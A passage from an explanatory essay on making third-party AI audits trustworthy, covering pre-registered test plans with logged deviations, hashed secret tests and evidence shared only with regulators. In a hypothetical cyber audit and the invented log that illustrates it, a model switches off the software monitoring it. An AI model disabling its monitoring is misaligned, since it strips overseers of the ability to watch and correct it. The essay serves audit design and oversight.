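If a term has to stay open to interpretation, two members of the audit team could score the evidence separately, and the report could state how often they agreed. A hospital could then distinguish verdicts on which the two disagreed from those on which they agreed throughout. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. For example, three engineers reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024 and missed many faults.

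### Changing the scope during an audit

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and during one test the model switches off the software monitoring it. A server that detected something odd about Ben's certificate outside the requested checks would not have to investigate it, but an auditor who ignored the model's behavior would be doing a poor job. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

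The same freedom could help an auditor who wants to please the client, by letting them drop a test that was going badly. The remedy is to register the plan in advance and log every departure from it, much as Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs. An invented log might look like this:

| Date | Entry | Reason | Had the auditor seen results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Plan: 200 hacking tasks; the model counts as dangerous if it solves at least 10% | None needed | No |
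| 12 March | Removed 15 tasks | The scoring software rejected correct answers | Yes |
| 18 March | Added a test of whether the model disables monitoring | It did so in one run | Yes |

The entry for 12 March could change the verdict. If the model solved 19 of the original 200 tasks, it scored 9.5% and stayed below the threshold. If it also failed all 15 removed tasks, its score is now 19 out of 185, or 10.3%, and it counts as dangerous. The auditor was probably right to remove faulty tasks, but readers should see both scores.

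Developers don't always log such changes. After the GPT-6 Astra launch, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. According to TNW, the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain what changed when they revise a published figure.

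A log also has limits. An auditor could run the tests privately, register a plan that suits the results, and then run the tests again officially. A plan such as "Assess cyber risk using appropriate methods" can be so vague that almost nothing counts as a departure from it. Even with a precise plan and an honest log, a reader without technical knowledge can't easily judge whether the reason for removing 15 tasks was good.

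### Secret tests that open later

Auditors have a good reason to hide their test questions, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. ARC Prize withholds some of its puzzles for the same reason, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the best scores only on the private and "semi-private" sets. But if nobody outside can read the questions, the tester could change them after seeing the results.

A hash can prevent that. On 1 March, the auditor puts the questions, the correct answers and the scoring rules in one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. A year later, the auditor publishes the file itself. Anyone can then compute its hash, compare it with the published one, and confirm that the file existed in this form on 1 March. Without the random number, someone could guess the contents of a short file, hash each guess and look for a match.

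A dishonest auditor could publish hashes of five different tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Preventing this would require the auditor to register which hash belongs to which audit before testing begins, and eventually to reveal every test.

The hash also doesn't keep the questions secret from the provider. Unless the auditor uses an enclave, the questions pass through the provider's computers, and the auditor depends on the provider's promise not to keep them or train on them.

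Outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't read. Even though SWE-bench Verified was public, OpenAI took 18 months to publish its findings about the faulty tests. If an auditor publishes a secret test after a year and readers discover that a third of the questions were broken, customers will have relied on the verdict for that whole year. The auditor also can't reuse a published test, and writing new questions for the next audit is expensive and makes the new scores harder to compare with the old ones.

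### Evidence only a regulator sees

Some test material, such as questions about making a biological weapon, may never be safe to publish. An auditor could give it to a regulator instead. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose showing some regulators the full audit report. The auditor could also publish a hash of the test, so that the regulator could confirm that the file it received has the same hash.

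This would also suit commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to avoid helping other AI developers, but that reason wouldn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that could prevent leaks. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. A confidential reader is more useful in such cases.

The hospital still sees none of the evidence. It has to trust the regulator's competence as well as the auditor's, and it may be in a country whose regulator received none of the evidence either. The regulator would also need staff who can recognise a bad biology question or a misleading statistic, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

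Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could examine a random sample of secret tests each year and publish the share with serious faults. The hospital would then know roughly how often a secret test has serious faults.
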